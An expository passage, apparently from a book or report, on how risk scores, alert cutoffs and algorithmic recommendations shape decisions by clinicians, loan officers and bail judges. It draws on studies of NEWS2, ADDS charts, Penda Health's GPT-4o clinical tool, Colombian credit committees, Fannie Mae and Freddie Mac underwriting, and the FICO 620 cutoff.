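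Data on outcomes give some support to the cutoff at 5. Among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those who first scored 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5 or 6. But these are averages for whole bands, and crossing the cutoff because of a rise in pulse from 90 to 91 is unlikely to double a patient's risk of death. The difference between bands is small at the next cutoff, since 13.3% of those who scored 7 or 8 died. The College also considered how many alerts each cutoff would produce, because too many would overwhelm the staff who have to respond. As with the cancer thresholds, the choice depends partly on what else those staff could be doing.

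### What colour adds to a chart

In Australia, a group of psychologists including Mark Horswill and Melany Christofidis tested how well people read different hospital charts. In *Supporting the detection of patient deterioration*, Preece, Hill and colleagues (2012) asked 45 doctors and nurses and 46 novices to find abnormal readings on six charts. Both groups were fastest and made the fewest errors with two versions of the Adult Deterioration Detection System (ADDS) chart, which members of the research group had helped design. In a follow-up experiment, doctors and nurses made up to 5.4 times as many errors with the worst chart as with the ADDS charts, even though they had experience with a design like the worst one.

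The six charts differed in many ways, so these results can't show whether colour was responsible. Christofidis (2015), in *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach*, therefore created eight versions of the ADDS chart, covering every combination of three design choices. The first was whether to shade the abnormal ranges in colour on the graph or list them in a separate table. The second was whether to plot readings as dots or write them as numbers. The third was whether to group the rows for recording points at the bottom of the page or put each beside its vital sign.

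The participants were 205 people with no experience of hospital charts, recruited at a university in Brisbane, of whom 188 were included in the analysis. After training, each looked at 64 charts showing real patients' data. Half the charts had one abnormal reading, and participants had to click on it or say that everything was normal. About half the participants saw charts that showed the points for each reading and the totals, and the rest saw charts without them.

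| Design choice | Time saved without points | Time saved with points | Reduction in error rate without points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour on the graph, not a separate table | 3.9 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 2.2 percentage points |
| Dots, not written numbers | 2.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 2.6 percentage points |
| Rows for points grouped, not separate | 0.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds lost | No clear difference |

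Colour helped most when people had to judge the readings for themselves. When the chart showed the points, colour saved less than a second and did not clearly reduce errors, presumably because people could look for a high score instead. This suggests that colour mostly serves the same purpose as a score but works faster.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate colour, because participants without it also had to look away from the graph to check the normal range, unless they remembered it. Plain lines marking the normal range on the graph might have worked almost as well. The experiment also tested only whether participants noticed an abnormal reading. They didn't have to decide whether to wake a doctor, so the experiment provides no evidence that colour makes staff more likely to act on a problem they have already seen.

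Clinicians' preferences were a poor guide to good design, as with the helicopter pilots who preferred the display that misled them. Most health professionals in an earlier survey preferred to see blood pressure and heart rate on the same graph, but nurses and novices were slower and made more errors when the two overlapped. In another of Christofidis's experiments, people calculated totals less accurately when the chart had them write down the intermediate steps. With NEWS2, an arithmetic error of one point can turn a 5 into a 4 and remove the requirement to call a doctor.

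Better charts may also help patients, but the evidence from hospitals is harder to interpret. Christofidis reports that clinical studies have linked the ADDS chart to a 45% reduction in cardiac arrests. In a 2010 trial by Mitchell and colleagues, deaths and unexpected admissions to intensive care fell after hospitals introduced a different colour-coded chart, but the hospitals also changed their monitoring policy and gave staff substantial training. In later laboratory tests, people made more errors with that chart than with the ADDS charts, so the policy and training may well have mattered more than the design.

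### When staff don't respond

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, which comes to the ward when a patient gets worse. Research cited in *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* found that in about 22% of calls to these teams, staff had earlier failed to respond to a documented trigger. Such failures were associated with a higher risk of death or an unplanned admission to intensive care. The reasons included inaccurate or poorly recorded vital signs, errors of judgment and reluctance to call for help. The 22% figure leaves out patients who met the criteria for a call but for whom nobody ever made one.

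For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024), Blythe, Naicker and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals about Q-ADDS, a digital warning tool. Q-ADDS calculates a score from 0 to 8 or more, and each range of scores has a mandatory response, from more frequent measurements to an immediate call to the emergency team. The larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts a year for 116,000 admissions, or 1.3 per admission.

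Most of the frustration was with the mandatory responses rather than the way the tool displayed risk. A junior doctor described getting calls at night about a patient whose blood pressure was normally 95 and had dropped to 89, just below the alert threshold of 90. The doctor said the system "takes away a lot of nurses' critical judgement". Several experienced nurses, however, had seen colleagues fail to act on their own suspicions because the score hadn't reached the threshold. A cutoff can therefore lead staff to do too little for patients who don't trigger an alert, as well as too much for those who do. An experiment that only counts responses to alerts would miss the first problem.

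Doctors and nurses wanted different outputs from the same tool. Doctors found the scores arbitrary and wanted the probability of a specific event, such as respiratory failure. Nurses cared more about recommendations for how to respond to each score, and one senior nurse said that few clinicians "think in terms of probabilities". This may reflect their jobs, since nurses have to decide whether to pass an alert on, while doctors have to work out what is wrong. Junior staff also valued the score as support when they asked a senior colleague for help, which resembles Albright's idea that a recommendation provides cover. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common these reactions are, but they show why one format may not suit everyone.

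Blythe and colleagues also cite several reviews that found little evidence that decision support based on prediction models improves outcomes in acute care. That doesn't mean that the alerts have no effect on staff. Suppose that 100 patients are going to get worse, an alert identifies 60 of them, staff respond properly to 80% of those alerts, and a proper response prevents harm in a quarter of cases. All these numbers are invented. The system then protects

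100 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 12 patients.

If a better display increased the response rate to 90%, it would protect 13.5. Staff would ignore half as many alerts, but a study that counted only deaths or emergencies would probably not detect the difference.

### A traffic light in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a more ambitious warning tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to review the officers' notes during the visit, and returned a colour, a reason and an action to consider.

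Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe what each colour required:

- Green meant no concerns. A tick appeared, and the officer didn't have to do anything.
- Yellow meant moderate concerns. A bell appeared, and the officer could choose whether to read the advice.
- Red meant a safety-critical problem. The officer had to read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but could then leave the decision unchanged.

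Red warnings therefore differed from yellow ones in how serious the problem was and how much they interrupted the officer, as well as in colour. The green tick was added late. Without it, officers had waited in case a warning was still coming.

Penda set the cutoffs by writing instructions and examples for the language model. Missing vital signs always triggered a red alert. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history also triggered many red alerts, but Penda relaxed that standard because meeting it would have required officers to change their note-taking too much. The colours therefore reflected both the risk to the patient and what Penda thought its staff could manage.

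The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half its officers access to the tool. For the others, the model ran in the background and recorded the colours without showing them. This design is useful for measuring deference because it shows how often a problem that would have triggered a red alert remained when nobody saw the warning.

At first the alerts made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red alert unresolved, although officers with the tool had to acknowledge every pop-up. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed colleagues to coach officers, and told each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

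The red pop-ups were apparently not enough by themselves, but we can't tell from the study how much of the later improvement came from coaching, comparison with colleagues or faster advice. By the end, the most responsive tenth of officers left almost no alerts unresolved, while those who left the most had started to get worse again.

Officers with the tool also learned to avoid red alerts. The share of their visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the group without the tool. The officers with the tool may have been practising better medicine or just writing notes that didn't trigger red alerts. To check, 108 doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In visits after the coaching began, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Neither reduction had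 been clear in the first month.

These ratings are better evidence than the colours, but the doctors saw only the notes, so more thorough notes could have looked like better care. Two doctors who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final colour for treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colours were informative, but an officer who took green to mean that the treatment was fine would have been wrong about a third of the time, by the doctors' standards.

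### Did the patients do better?

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients didn't respond to the calls.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe a later trial focused on patient outcomes in 16 of Penda's clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

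Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic provided 23% of the patients in one group and 9% in the other. Neither comparison shows a clear effect. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, so a benefit that large is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

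Officers followed the advice in red alerts fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, although an expert panel judged 92% of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Red alerts appeared when the model disagreed with what the officer had written, so how often officers followed them comes closer to measuring reliance than ordinary agreement does, though officers might have made some of the changes anyway.

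The panel considered the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they had followed at least part of it in at least 484 of the cases the panel criticised. The American sepsis doctors often made good decisions when they followed advice partway, because the advice was poor. In Kenya the advice was usually good, so following only part of it was more often a mistake. Newer language models are more accurate than GPT-4o, but they would not solve this problem unless officers also followed more of their advice.

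Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives or enforcement for using the tool. That makes it a fairer test of the warnings in ordinary practice, and it may explain part of the weak result. The trial also started in the same network four days after the earlier study ended. Some officers in the control group may already have learned which mistakes turned the light red, and those habits could have narrowed the difference between the groups.

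The panel rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had the tool. But the tool made no clear difference to antibiotic prescriptions for fever, and most patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does. Some benefits may also be too rare for a trial of this size to detect. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in events as rare as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

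## How do credit scores and automated underwriting findings shape loan officers' decisions?

A score can change a loan officer's decision by providing new information about the borrower. It can also make the officer's work easier for colleagues to check, and in the US mortgage market a favourable result can protect the lender from losses. An experiment in Colombia was designed to separate the first two effects. The rulebooks of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders, explain the third.

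### Credit committees in Colombia

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small unsecured loans to small businesses. Few of its customers have audited accounts, so loan officers collect the financial figures themselves. For a restaurant, an officer might count the tables served at lunch and multiply by the average price of a meal.

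A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then reviews the application, usually in about five minutes. It can approve the loan, often for a different amount, or reject it. It can also send the officer back for more information, or refer the application to a regional manager, whose base wage is four to eight times the officer's. These last two options are expensive for the bank, but committee members earn the same bonus whoever approves the loan, so they have little financial reason to avoid referring hard cases.

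The bank had hired consultants to build a model that estimated each applicant's chance of default. The model used only facts that were already in the file, and it gave no advice. For four months from November 2010, committees in eight branches followed one of three procedures, which a random number generator picked for each application as the discussion began:

- In 335 cases, the committee saw the usual file without a score.
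- In 563 cases, it saw the score from the start.
- In 523 cases, it made a provisional decision without the score, knowing that the score would appear straight afterwards. It could then change its mind.

Without a score, committees reached a decision on 89% of applications. The score raised that by 4.6 percentage points, which cut the share of undecided cases by about 42%. Committees also spent 16% longer per application, with the extra time going mainly to the applications that took longest anyway. They seem to have worked through hard cases that they would otherwise have left undecided.

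The score had no clear effect on how many loans the bank made, their average size or how often borrowers defaulted, so its main effect was on who made the decision. Committees could still have deferred to the score to some extent. If they lent more to people with good scores and less to people with bad ones, average loan size might not change, just as Hanson's stricter and more lenient bail decisions offset each other in Dane County.

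Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that had no scores. Default rates fell by 1.2 percentage points in the branches with scores, from a base of about 9.5%. This result was borderline significant, and comparing sixteen branches gives weaker evidence than the randomised trial.

### The effect of a score nobody had seen yet

The third procedure tested whether committees responded to the information in the score or to the fact that others would see it.

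| What the committee had | Rise in the share of applications decided, compared with no score |
|---|---|
| Score from the start | 3.8 percentage points |
| Score expected but not yet shown | 3.9 percentage points |
| The same cases after the score appeared | 5.2 percentage points |

About three-quarters of the increase under the third procedure (3.9/5.2) came before anyone saw the score. Committees hardly ever revised their provisional answers after seeing it. In *The Incentive Effect of IT*, an earlier version of the paper, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) report that no committee reversed a provisional rejection and only one referred a case to the regional manager after provisionally deciding it. If committees had wanted the score only for its information, they should have given a careless provisional answer, waited for the score and then revised their answer.

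A likely explanation is that members expected the score to expose them. Normally, only the officer who visited the business knows how reliable its figures are. When the whole committee is about to see a risk estimate, a member who wants to refer an easy case to the regional manager may look lazy, and an officer who has exaggerated a friend's prospects may get caught. The bank did not tie pay to the score, and nobody outside the committee saw the provisional decisions, so members were probably worried mostly about their reputation with each other, including the branch manager.

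Paravisini and Schoar can't identify the exact mechanism. They also suggest that a score may embolden a committee, because members can use it to justify a loan that later goes bad. This explanation resembles Albright's theory that recommendations protect judges from blame, although the score didn't come with a recommendation. The explanation is less convincing for decisions that committees made before they knew whether the score would support them.

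There are other reasons to be cautious about the monitoring explanation. A provisional decision isn't binding, so a committee may make one more readily than a final decision. To rule this out, the trial would have needed a group that made provisional decisions but received no score afterwards. The gap between applications with and without scores also disappeared by the third month, as committees began to decide more of the applications that had no score. Paravisini and Schoar think members had learned to guess the scores from the files. That fits the monitoring explanation only if members also knew that their colleagues could guess the scores.

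The numbers are also small. The 3.9-point rise represents about 20 applications. The further rise after the score appeared represents about seven and could easily be chance, so the three-quarters figure is very uncertain. Still, the trial is decent evidence that a raw score with no advice can change how people work, even when they could have worked out the same information themselves.

### How a mortgage application becomes a finding

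US mortgage lenders get something closer to a recommendation. Many sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which each provide an automated system that assesses a loan before the sale. Fannie Mae's is Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's is Loan Product Advisor.

The lender first enters the application and the borrower's credit report. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists what its system considers. The factors from the credit report include late payments, the share of available credit in use, foreclosures and recent applications for credit. The system also considers the size of the down payment, the borrower's savings, the ratio of debts to income, and the type of property. Some information can only help the borrower. For example, both systems can check a year of bank records for regular rent payments or healthy cash flow.

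The system then estimates the risk that the borrower will fall seriously behind on payments and converts that estimate into an underwriting finding. Fannie Mae's system separately checks whether the loan meets the company's other rules, so its findings often have two parts.

| Finding | Acceptable credit risk? | What the lender can do next | Relief from liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae: Approve/Eligible | Yes | Meet the listed conditions and sell the loan | Yes, within limits |
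| Fannie Mae: Approve/Ineligible | Yes, but the loan fails another test | Correct and resubmit, or underwrite manually | No |
| Fannie Mae: Refer with Caution | No | Correct and resubmit, or in some cases underwrite manually | No |
| Fannie Mae: Out of Scope | Not assessed | Underwrite manually, if the rules allow it | No |
| Freddie Mac: Accept | Yes | Meet the listed conditions and sell the loan | Yes, within limits |
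| Freddie Mac: Caution | No | Change the application and resubmit, or underwrite manually | Much less |

A finding also affects the paperwork. Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) explains that the system lists steps for completing the file and shows some messages only with certain findings. At Freddie Mac, an Accept can let the lender skip the appraisal or use automated checks of the borrower's income and savings. According to Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor FAQ*, loans with a Caution don't get either option.

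In manual underwriting, a person at the lender assesses the risk under the company's written rules. Under Fannie Mae's *Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025), the lender is "fully responsible" for evaluating the risk of each such loan, checking the credit report, confirming that the loan meets the rules and documenting how it reached its conclusion. Fannie Mae also uses Desktop Underwriter as its standard for assessing the risk of every mortgage it buys, including those underwritten manually.

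### Why a finding is more than advice

Formally, the lender makes the decision. Fannie Mae requires it to approve or decline each application, and Freddie Mac says loan originators are free to ignore its underwriting system's suggestions for improving an application. But an automated underwriting finding also changes what the lender could lose.

When a lender sells a mortgage, it makes contractual promises about the loan, known as representations and warranties. One is that the borrower met the buyer's credit standards. If Fannie Mae later finds that a loan it bought didn't meet its rules, it can make the lender buy the loan back or cover the loss. A default alone isn't enough, because the lender must also have broken a promise, but one mistake in an old file can be very expensive.

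Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2026) removes much of this risk for loans with an Approve/Eligible finding. The lender no longer has to promise that the borrower was creditworthy or that the loan met the eligibility rules. It must still submit complete and accurate data, and it remains responsible for the property's condition and value unless a separate waiver applies. The limited waiver doesn't cover loans with any other finding. Out of Scope loans are excluded "even if the underwriter believes that the mortgage should be approved".

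Suppose that a lender earns g from selling a loan, and that buying it back would cost L. If the chance of having to buy it back is q, the loan is worth making when

g > q × L.

The table uses invented numbers for a single borrower, with g at $3,000 and L at $60,000.

| | Chance of a buyback (q) | Expected cost (q × L) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the waiver | 1% | $600 | $2,400 |
| Without the waiver | 6% | $3,600 | −$600 |

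The lender should make the loan in the first case and refuse it in the second, even if its own view of the borrower is the same in both. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people fear a larger penalty for mistakes they make by going against advice. Here a contract imposes that penalty on a company that can calculate its cost. The real difference in liability may be smaller, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also limit buybacks for loans that meet separate criteria, such as a good payment history.

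Under Fannie Mae's *Invalidation of Limited Waiver of Representations and Warranties* (2015), a lender that wants to keep the waiver must review the whole file for information that the system didn't have or that contradicts what it did have. If the lender finds grounds to set the recommendation aside, the waiver ends. This rule should discourage blind deference to the system, but an underwriter who looks hard for problems may cause the lender to lose the waiver.

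Fannie Mae lets lenders use approved outside software to calculate the income of self-employed borrowers, but it relieves them of liability for errors in the calculation only if they make no manual changes to the result.

Freddie Mac's wording makes little difference to these incentives. The company calls Accept and Caution "risk classes", and "Caution" sounds more like a risk band than a recommendation. In *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* (2024), Freddie Mac tells loan originators that a Caution "is not rejection", but acknowledges that some might treat it as "a hard stop". The category's name matters less than what happens to the cases in it, as with the "medium risk" band in NEWS2.

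Some lenders do make it a hard stop. In UHM's *TPO Freddie Mac Standard Product Summary*, the mortgage lender requires an Accept and forbids manual underwriting. An officer who handles that product can't override a Caution at all. (Many lenders have treated a credit score of 620 as a similar dividing line.)

The finding can also change how much a buyer can borrow. Freddie Mac's Home Possible programme is for borrowers with limited incomes. If one of the borrowers won't live in the home, Freddie Mac's *Home Possible Mortgage* (2026) allows a loan of up to 95% of the property's value with an Accept, but only 90% with manual underwriting. On a $300,000 home, the minimum down payment rises from $15,000 to $30,000. Some buyers who could persuade a human underwriter that they're a good risk won't have the extra $15,000.

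### Changing the application instead of the decision

An officer who gets an unfavourable finding can follow it, override it, or change the application and try again.

Both companies encourage this. Since October 2024, Freddie Mac's system has shown lenders when a Caution loan is close to an Accept and which change might be enough. In one of its training examples, the suggested change is an extra down payment of $25,100. Fannie Mae's *Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023) similarly advises lenders to check the data, look for missing income or a larger down payment, and resubmit the application before turning to manual underwriting.

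This can be good for everyone, because a larger down payment reduces the risk and a borrower with undeclared income may deserve a better finding. But it also gives officers a reason to look for favourable facts and stop when the finding changes. Desktop Underwriter warns lenders about unusually many resubmissions because they may indicate data manipulation. Paravisini and Schoar found no sign that officers in Colombia changed how they collected information once scores arrived, but the score didn't determine the outcome there. They cite research by Berg, Puri and Rocholl on a bank that based lending solely on a score and paid officers by volume, where officers did distort the information they entered.

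Resubmission also makes agreement between the officer and the system a poor measure of a finding's influence. Suppose an officer gets a Caution, persuades the borrower to pay $25,100 more, gets an Accept and approves the loan. A researcher who sees only the last finding will record that the officer and the system agreed. The first finding changed the size of the loan, but the researcher won't count it as either deference or an override.

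### Overrides in each direction

Liability rules discourage lenders from overriding an unfavourable finding to approve a loan much more than from overriding a favourable one to refuse it. A lender that approves a loan after a Refer with Caution has to do more work and accept more liability, whereas a lender that refuses an applicant with a favourable finding loses only the profit on that loan. This suggests that lenders will follow unfavourable findings more closely, as immigration officers did with advice to detain. However, loan officers who earn a commission on each loan have an incentive to approve loans despite unfavourable findings.

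After a favourable finding, a lender may still refuse a loan because it can't verify the borrower's income or discovers that the house is worth less than the price. The system assessed the data entered before these problems emerged, so counting every such refusal as an override would exaggerate how often officers disagree with its assessment of risk.

It is also hard to tell whether overrides improve lending, because a refused loan has no repayment record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 applicants get a favourable finding and an officer refuses 50 of them. Another 100 get an unfavourable finding and the officer approves 20. The lender will eventually know how many of the 950 and the 20 repaid, but it will never know how many of the 50 would have.

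| Share of the 50 who would have defaulted | Bad loans avoided | Good loans lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 40 |
| 4% | 2 | 48 |

If a default costs the lender ten times what a good loan earns, the refusals were a good idea in the first case and a bad one in the second, but the lender's records would be the same in both. Even the overrides to approve are hard to judge. If one of the 20 defaults, the default rate is 5%, but nobody can tell whether the officer picked the best applicants without knowing how the other 80 would have done. Refused borrowers may get a loan elsewhere, but their repayment there is an imperfect guide because the terms may differ.

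A randomised trial could avoid part of this problem by varying whether officers may override a model, instead of comparing the cases in which they chose to. If loans performed better where officers could override it, the officers might have useful information that the model lacked. But a lender can also improve its loan performance by refusing more applicants, including good ones, so repayment records alone couldn't show that officers were right to refuse applicants the model would have approved.

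## Do decisions jump at a score cutoff when the risk does not?

A regression discontinuity compares decisions about people just above and just below a cutoff, who have almost the same risk, to see whether decisions change suddenly there. The table uses invented numbers for a court where the tool recommends detention at 19 points or more.

| Score | Risk of misconduct | Advice | Defendants released |
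|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 24% | Release | 80% |
| 18 | 25% | Release | 79% |
| 19 | 26% | Detain | 65% |
| 20 | 27% | Detain | 64% |

Each additional point on the risk score normally lowers the release rate by 1 percentage point, but going from 18 to 19 lowers it by 14. Something other than risk must change at the cutoff to cause about 13 of those 14 percentage points. The method estimates this extra drop.

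A jump of this kind proves that the cutoff matters, but not that the judge deferred to the label or the advice, because other things may change at the same score. If the county offers supervised release only to people with 18 points or fewer, a judge who never looked at the tool's advice would still release fewer people at 19, because supervised release would no longer be an option. A rule that requires a supervisor's approval for release, or a form with "detain" already filled in, could have the same effect if it applied only from 19 points up.

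### A city where the top score means detention

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant up to 30 points for the risk of a new arrest and groups the points into scores from 1 to 6. It does the same for the risk of missing court. The judge sees the two scores, the facts behind them, the charges and a recommendation. The tool recommends detention for everyone with a new-arrest score of 6 (about 16% of cases) and some form of release for everyone else.

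The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points between scores of 5 and 6, where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, and prosecutors almost never attended, so courtroom argument probably explains little of the drop. In Dane County, by contrast, the printout changed what the lawyers argued about. The score and the recommendation changed together, so we can't tell from the drop in releases which one judges responded to.

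Judges also departed from the advice a lot. They overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

These figures partly depend on who could pay bail, because Angelova and colleagues count people as released if they got out before trial, including by paying bail. Of the people released against advice to detain, 82% had been given money bail. Suppose the tool recommends detaining two defendants, and the judge sets bail at $5,000 for each, with a $500 deposit required for release. If only one of them has $500, the judge has treated both the same way, but the data show one override and one decision to follow the advice.

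The overrides in the other direction are also ambiguous. A pretrial officer can recommend overriding the tool, nearly always to detain someone. Officers had recommended an override in 31% of the cases where a person stayed in jail even though the tool advised release. In that 31%, the judge may have deferred to the officer instead of the tool.

Judges can become more or less likely to follow advice even when the report they see stays the same. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This fits the theory that people follow advice partly to avoid blame, since a mistaken release hurts a judge more when an election is near.

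At Virginia's cutoff for diverting low-risk offenders, as at the city's, the label and the advice changed at the same score, so either could have caused the jump in sentences. The size of that jump also depends on how researchers measure it. Stevenson and Doleac found a 23% difference in sentences on a logarithmic scale, but in months the difference was 1.75 out of an average of 10.7, or about 16% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 3.3 months).

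### Were the overrides accurate?

A judge may override a tool because she disagrees with its estimates of who is risky, or because she accepts them but thinks jail is worse than the tool's designers thought. Only the first kind of override can be inaccurate. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with those the tool would produce at the same release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of them commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or get arrested again. The researchers estimate that if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores instead, the misconduct rate would have been about 13%. Since the same number of people are released in both cases, the difference of about 3 percentage points comes from her choice of whom to release and not from her leniency.

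As in Dane County, nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers could estimate this because defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less by chance, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. For everyone below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group.

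On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. An estimated 69% would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random.

I find that last result hard to believe. Of the people whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, yet the estimate for all defendants is only 14.7%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, both figures can be right only if the people they detained would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%:

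0.83 × 15.9 + 0.17 × 9 ≈ 14.7.

The detained defendants would then have been much safer than the released ones, although they had about twice as many prior arrests on average. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 point, and if the true figure were 16%, the detained group's rate would also be about 16%. The estimated share of judges who did worse than chance also depends heavily on the method. It is 41% without an adjustment for the time of the shift and 92% when the researchers fit a curve instead of a straight line.

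The comparison with the tool is more robust. In the study's main checks, which included different definitions of misconduct and different groups of defendants, between 74% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. But those checks also depend on extending the line to detained defendants. If the line is too low, the tool looks better than it is.

The more accurate judges also responded to the tool. Their release rates fell by 16.3 percentage points at the cutoff, compared with 13.1 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups seem to have differed more in how they used facts outside the tool. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less accurate judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next few shifts, while the more accurate judges' rate barely changed.

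### Why lenders treated 620 as special

The longest debate over a score cutoff concerns the US mortgage market. A FICO score summarises a borrower's credit history. Most scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means less risk. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally likely to repay, but lenders treated them quite differently in the years before the financial crisis.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, blamed securitisation, in which lenders sell their loans to firms that bundle them and sell the repayments to investors. They argued that investors used a rule of thumb, preferring loans with scores of at least 620. A lender who expects to sell a loan loses less if the borrower defaults, so it has less reason to check things like whether the borrower's job is secure. If so, lenders would have checked borrowers less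 carefully just above 620 than just below it.

Keys and colleagues looked at more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's finances, more than twice as many were securitised just above a credit score of 620 as just below. The loans above the cutoff also defaulted more often, by 10–25% of the 5% average rate, even though the borrowers had slightly better scores. For loans with full documentation, the number securitised jumped at 600 instead, but the default rate didn't. The researchers took this to mean that careless checking does less harm when the paperwork already covers most of what a lender needs to know.

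Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, replied that lenders had adopted the cutoff as a rule for how carefully to check applicants. In a 1995 letter to lenders, Freddie Mac called for a basic review above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a "particularly detailed review" below 620. Fannie Mae set similar tiers. Neither company refused loans below 620, but lenders who sold to them were contractually required to follow the guidelines. The companies also built the cutoffs into their underwriting software, so an applicant at 620 was more likely to get an "approve" than a similar applicant at 619, whose file often went to a human underwriter.

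Bubb and Kaufman's model shows how such a rule could raise defaults by itself. Let x be the chance that a borrower repays, c the cost of investigating as a share of the loan, and s the chance that an investigation exposes a borrower who would default. If a default loses the whole loan, investigating pays when

(1 − x) × s > c, or x < 1 − c/s.

With c at 1% and s at 20% (my numbers), the lender investigates applicants whose chance of repaying is below 95%. Just below that cutoff, 5% of applicants would default, but the lender catches a fifth of them by investigating, so about 4% of the approved loans default. Just above the cutoff, the lender doesn't investigate and 5% default. This jump of about a quarter in the default rate is not caused by selling the loans.

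In this example the investigation turns away only 1% of applicants, so the model can't explain why the number of low-documentation loans doubled. Paperwork may explain part of the increase. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the amount of documentation a lender requires is itself part of screening. If lenders asked applicants at 619 for more documents, some loans at 619 would have counted as full-documentation but as low-documentation at 620.

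Their main objection is that Keys and colleagues' primary data contained only securitised loans. The next table, with invented numbers, shows why that matters.

| | Score of 619 | Score of 620 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 100 | 200 |
| Share securitised | 80% | 80% |
| Loans securitised | 80 | 160 |

Twice as many loans are securitised just above a credit score of 620 as just below it, but each loan above the cutoff is no easier to sell. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans lenders had kept, and found that the number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620 and 660 but the share securitised did not.

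Keys and colleagues had already considered whether lenders chose 620 for their own reasons. They pointed to New Jersey and Georgia, which passed laws against predatory lending that made loans harder to securitise. The jumps at 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned afterwards. Bubb and Kaufman answer that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and they find no effect of the laws on the share of loans securitised.

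Keys and colleagues then objected that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans sold to private firms. Bubb and Kaufman found that 18% of the loans in their main sample for 2003–2007 had been owned by both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found that defaults jumped but securitisation did not among loans too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) later used data on both securitised and bank-held loans, and defended the original claim for low-documentation subprime loans.

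Bubb and Kaufman seem to have the better explanation of where the cutoff came from, since the letters set it out years before the loans were made. Securitisation may still have weakened screening in other ways. Both sides agree that lenders checked applicants less carefully just above 620, and neither explanation requires loan officers to have believed that 620 was much safer than 619. An officer who approved one applicant and investigated the other may just have been doing what the contract required.

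### Newborns at 1,500 grams and patients at 80

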